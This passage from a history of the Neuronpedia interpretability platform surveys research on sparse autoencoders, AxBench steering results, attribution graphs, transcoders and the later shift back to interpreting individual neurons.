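*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods, including SAEs, could detect concepts in text and steer a model towards them. The Stanford researchers tested 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. This should have given SAEs an advantage.

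To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and had another language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. For SAEs, they set the scale of α using each feature's highest activation, which they looked up on Neuronpedia.

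The main competing methods were simple. Difference-in-means averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as the steering direction. Prompting tells the model to mention the concept. LoRA is a lightweight form of finetuning that trains a small number of extra weights. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

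| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs at steering. SAEs averaged 0.165. A response with no zeros scores at least 1, so more than 80% of the SAE-steered responses scored zero on at least one criterion.

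Difference-in-means also did better than SAEs but was still far behind prompting, so much of the problem seems to lie in steering with a single fixed direction. However, a new method that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks, also with one direction per concept, reached 0.543, so fixed directions can work much better than those from SAEs or difference-in-means.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor results. When they selected the best feature for each concept using labelled examples instead of Neuronpedia's labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs usually did contain a feature that could detect the concept, but selecting by label had missed it. However, the better-chosen features were no better at steering, and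 a classifier that only counts words did almost as well at detection, so the detection test wasn't a demanding test of understanding.

AxBench also can't test the main argument for SAEs, which is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Difference-in-means needs examples of the concept in advance. SAEs therefore have an advantage for exploring an unfamiliar model, but this doesn't help someone who already knows what they want the model to do.

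Neuronpedia added AxBench to its site, and a way to search the directions the Stanford team had trained as an alternative to SAE features. It deserves credit for this, because it is a platform for SAE research and the paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

### Google DeepMind's doubts, and a partial rebuttal

On 26 March 2025 the team that had made Gemma Scope published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts not seen in training. Classifiers that used a small number of SAE features learned the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still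 thought them useful for exploration.

This result was more convincing than another critical paper from outside would have been, because the team had put so much work into SAEs and would presumably have preferred a better outcome. But it covered only one kind of task, in which researchers knew the target in advance. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, so it evidently still saw some value in SAEs.

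Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) continued the dispute over steering in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that Neuronpedia's labels had made AxBench unfair to SAEs. They replaced those labels with tags from users' posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

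With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several of the Stack Exchange sites but still scored below prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the labels described the features' effects fairly accurately. The remaining gap presumably comes from the harm steering does to the rest of the response. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

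This is a good result for SAEs, but weaker than the claim in the paper's title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on theirs. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because "baseball" is an easier request than many of Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA would probably have improved too.

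Another difference is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever pairs of features and tags matched best. The features they selected steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from picking good features. Together, the two papers suggest that some SAE features are good for steering, but that someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may well not find one for it, and should usually just write a prompt.

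### The open-source release

Lin published Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025, five days after Google DeepMind reported its negative results. The timing was a coincidence, since he had decided on the release two months earlier. He had put most major new features on hold to clean up and document the code.

Lin's main reason for opening the code was that his team had become a bottleneck. Every collaboration, including AxBench, needed new functions on the site, which Decode's engineers had to build and then check with the researchers. Lin hoped researchers could now write the technical parts themselves while his team handled the interface and the servers. He still expected to do most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

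The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. It consists of separate services, mainly the website, the database, a server that runs the models and another that writes and scores labels. A laboratory can replace any of them. For example, it could connect Neuronpedia's website to its own server for a private model, if that server accepts the same requests and returns answers in the same format. It could also run everything on its own machines and keep the data private.

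Lin also released more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, with over 60 million features and other directions, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations (roughly 50 per feature). For many researchers this was probably more useful than the code, because anyone could now study the labels in bulk, for instance to measure how often they are wrong, without sending millions of requests to the site.

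Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code wasn't documented or organised well enough for other people to use. That turned out to be at least partly true. In April 2026, two years after the relaunch, the guide to generating new dashboards was still marked "under construction", according to a copy of the project's GitHub page at Ecosyste.ms. One of its ten steps was to email Lin to have the results uploaded, so adding an SAE to the site still required someone at Decode to do part of the work by hand.

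By then, 794 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, and other accounts held 98 copies of it. These numbers show interest, but many such copies never lead to further work. There is better evidence that outsiders contribute data and supporting software. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs from independent researchers such as Andy Arditi and from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Chanin and colleagues also credit Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas, whose libraries for reading and changing models' activations now power many of Neuronpedia's servers. But those libraries are separate projects, and it is less clear how much of Neuronpedia's own code has come from people outside Decode.

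## Attribution graphs and the move beyond sparse autoencoders (June 2025 to November 2026)

Neuronpedia's next major tool was also built on an outside library. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, described a way to map how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, then wrote an open-source version called circuit-tracer, and Neuronpedia built a web interface for it. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced the interface as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic. Anyone could type in a prompt and get an attribution graph within seconds, at first only for Gemma 2 2B.

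A feature dashboard shows when a feature fires. An attribution graph is an attempt to also show, for a single prompt, what made the feature fire and how the model then uses it.

### Making an attribution graph

The hardest parts of a model to trace are the MLP layers, because their neurons respond to their inputs in a nonlinear way. The method therefore replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder uses the MLP's input **x** to predict the MLP's output, with a small number of active features:

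$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

Here **e** is the transcoder's error. The graph includes these errors as separate nodes that nobody can interpret. With the errors added back, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Without them, Anthropic's replacement model matched the original's output in only about half of cases.

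The software next runs the prompt once, records how strongly each token position reads from every other position, and holds these attention patterns fixed. A feature's effect on the input of a later feature is then a matter of multiplication and addition. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\,\big(\mathbf{r}_t^{\top} J\,\mathbf{d}_s\big)$$

where *f*ₛ is the activation of *s*, **d**ₛ is the direction it writes, **r**ₜ is the direction that *t* reads, and *J* adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4, and each unit of it added 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them would have a weight of 2.

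Most of these arrows hardly matter, so the last step is pruning. The software rescales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiplies them along every path to the output. If "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 40% of the input to the answer, that path gives "Texas" an influence of 12%. The software then removes nodes with little total influence, and the user can group similar features among the rest into "supernodes".

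Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why. OpenMOSS, another research group, later extended the method to break attention into interpretable parts as well, and Neuronpedia added OpenMOSS's graphs in April 2026.

### The Dallas example

In August 2025 Neuronpedia added steering to its graphs, so that users could test what they thought they saw. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas, then combined Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. Lin changed these steps one at a time:

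| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Without the "capital" step, the model output the state instead of its capital. It still output a capital without "Texas", but New York's. The Sacramento result is the most convincing because Lin chose California in advance, and the model output its capital rather than a more famous city such as Los Angeles. The "capital" step apparently still worked but received a different state.

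Lin wrote that these results didn't prove the hypothesis but were "still pretty strong evidence". That seems right, since other mechanisms could produce the same answers. On a nearly identical prompt, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B also uses shortcuts that go directly from Dallas to Austin. Lin's tests can't show how much the answer depended on these shortcuts, because negative steering can push against a direction as well as switch it off, and pushing against "Texas" might weaken "Austin" by every route at once.

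### Early use, and labels for graphs

By 13 June 2025 users had made almost 5,000 graphs, and Neuronpedia had recently had a record 100,000 API calls in one day. API calls are a poor measure of the number of users because one researcher's script can make thousands of them. By early August users had made more than 7,000 graphs, an average of about 40 new graphs a day since mid-June. This is respectable for a specialised research tool, but it isn't evidence that the graphs led to discoveries.

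Outsiders had also begun to improve Neuronpedia's open-source code. In June, Lin thanked three contributors by username and apologised for a backlog of contributions that the team had been too busy with the graphs to review.

Graphs needed better labels than dashboards did because users have to read dozens of labels at once. The older method, based on OpenAI's, focused on the tokens where a feature fired, but many features in a model's later layers are about the token that comes next. Neuronpedia's new method gives the labelling model a separate list of the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations, as well as the tokens the feature promotes. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, the method shows ten promoted tokens and 24 tokens of text around each peak activation, and is an attempt to replicate the labelling Anthropic used for its own graphs.

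With the old method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled one layer 20 feature "citation numbers". The new method labeled it "say 8" because the next token was "8" in every example. It also cut a 23-word label for another feature to "sounds". Lin acknowledged that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer passages, though he hadn't yet found a case.

The "say 8" label has a different problem. Lin mentioned that this feature promotes tokens unrelated to the number 8. The label therefore describes the text that follows the feature's activation, and it is unclear whether the feature makes the model say "8". It might do so through later layers, whose effects the list of promoted tokens does not reflect. Steering the feature would be a simple way to check.

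### The joint study

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a study by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, came out in August 2025 and involved Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and the interpretability company Goodfire. Four teams split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder.

The main choice was between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. A per-layer feature writes only to the output of its own layer, while a cross-layer feature can also write to every later layer. If a model carries the same concept through ten layers, one cross-layer feature may be able to replace ten per-layer features. But a cross-layer feature needs a separate output direction for each layer it writes to. For a 12-layer model, that means 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 sets of output directions instead of 12.

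The researchers compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders using a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On 260 prompts for GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher, even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". This was reassuring because Neuronpedia's first graphs used per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope.

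As with SAEs, doing better on a standard measure didn't always make a transcoder more useful. Adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders improved their reconstructions but not their replacement scores on GPT-2, although it helped somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B. In another test, the researchers trained the transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

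Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the graphs. In many cases, error nodes carried so much of the influence that nobody could trace the important steps. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs instead showed a collection of "lookup table" features for particular combinations of numbers. The transcoders had apparently broken up the underlying structure, and a user who looked only at the graph would misunderstand how the model does arithmetic.

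### New tools in 2026

Most of the tools that Neuronpedia added in 2026 don't use SAE features. For example, it added natural language autoencoders in May through another collaboration with Anthropic. In these, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of feature labels, but they can include plausible but false details even when the reconstruction is good.

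HeadVis followed in June and lets people explore more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models. Each attention layer contains several heads, which separately determine what information each token position takes from the others. In August, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which it advertises as fast, easy-to-use software for running models and reading their activations. It has 34 standard hook points, which are named places where a program can read or change an activation. Developers of different models often name the same part differently, so standard names let researchers reuse their code across models.

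The Jacobian lens, from July, is for finding concepts that a model uses but doesn't write down. Neuronpedia illustrates it with the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Alibaba's model Qwen answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, so it presumably represents "spider" internally before it answers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that models keep such intermediate concepts in a kind of shared workspace, and the lens is a way to inspect it.

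A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over a large number of token positions to get one fixed conversion from activations to words for each layer. There is no dictionary of features to train or label. But some positions give such noisy results that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the bad ones. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They also put a demo on Neuronpedia.

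### The return to neurons

On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia returned to neurons, the units it had started with. It released 8.6 million of them from nine models, about 28 times as many as OpenAI had labelled in 2023, along with 1.3 million community explanations. The explanations cover at most about 15% of the neurons. Language models probably wrote most of them, since the 2023 game had collected at most 20,000. The release also included ICA Lens, presumably the toolkit described in *ICA Lens*, which looks for directions that respond selectively to certain words or topics and also avoids training a large dictionary.

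The case for using neurons instead of SAE features had grown throughout the year. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traced circuits directly with neurons. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, in which SAEs did poorly at steering. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 paper on labelling neurons, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, the main reason for building SAEs. He calls this a working hypothesis.

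In many newer models, a neuron multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. When interpreting a neuron, researchers now treat the two signs as separate units and focus on the strongest activations. They also look at what the neuron adds to the output, as well as the text that activates it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to both a password-cracking program and the Bible. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Bible prompt is about the John credited with the fourth Gospel. Without that link the neuron would seem polysemantic, and the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two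 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Goodfire's main technical evidence, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out the day after Neuronpedia's release. Its first author, Curt Tigges, had previously worked at Decode. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a few of its many small MLPs to run on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

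AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. More impressively, after a neuron was switched off, putting back activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

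It is less clear how well these results generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and tested 23 models with the same limit on lost accuracy. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% for Goodfire's Qwen model. The share fell as the models grew, but the largest Gemma still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so there would be more to read even if each one were readable. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures, but expected at least some of the work to carry over.

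### What this means for learned features

Stepan Shabalin and Piotrowski, who had both helped to develop transcoders, made the most direct comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Piotrowski had co-written circuit-tracer, and Shabalin had worked with him on the joint study. They examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of the features were close copies of single neurons, reading and writing nearly the same directions. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

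They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one closely matched a feature in the other, and about half of those were copies of neurons. These transcoders mostly fail the agreement check that Bloom had wanted for SAEs, which is a serious problem for a database of features. Neurons don't have this problem, since everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones.

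The features that weren't copies of neurons also contributed little to matching the MLP's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how similarly the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron copies alone, and 0.05 for the other features.

However, transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately and were far better at finding specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret across their full activation range. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combines neurons into a cleaner "red" feature.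 Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

Their results apply less directly to most of the SAEs discussed so far. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study SAEs of that kind. They also used only base models and mostly English text, and tested only small changes to the input. They suggest not using transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models, but say that superposition in such models needs more study.

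In practical use, neurons seem to share some of the SAEs' weaknesses. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is similar to Google DeepMind's earlier result for SAEs. Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They also need no extra training. Someone exploring an MLP should therefore probably start with its neurons, and train a transcoder only if the neurons turn out to be too coarse.
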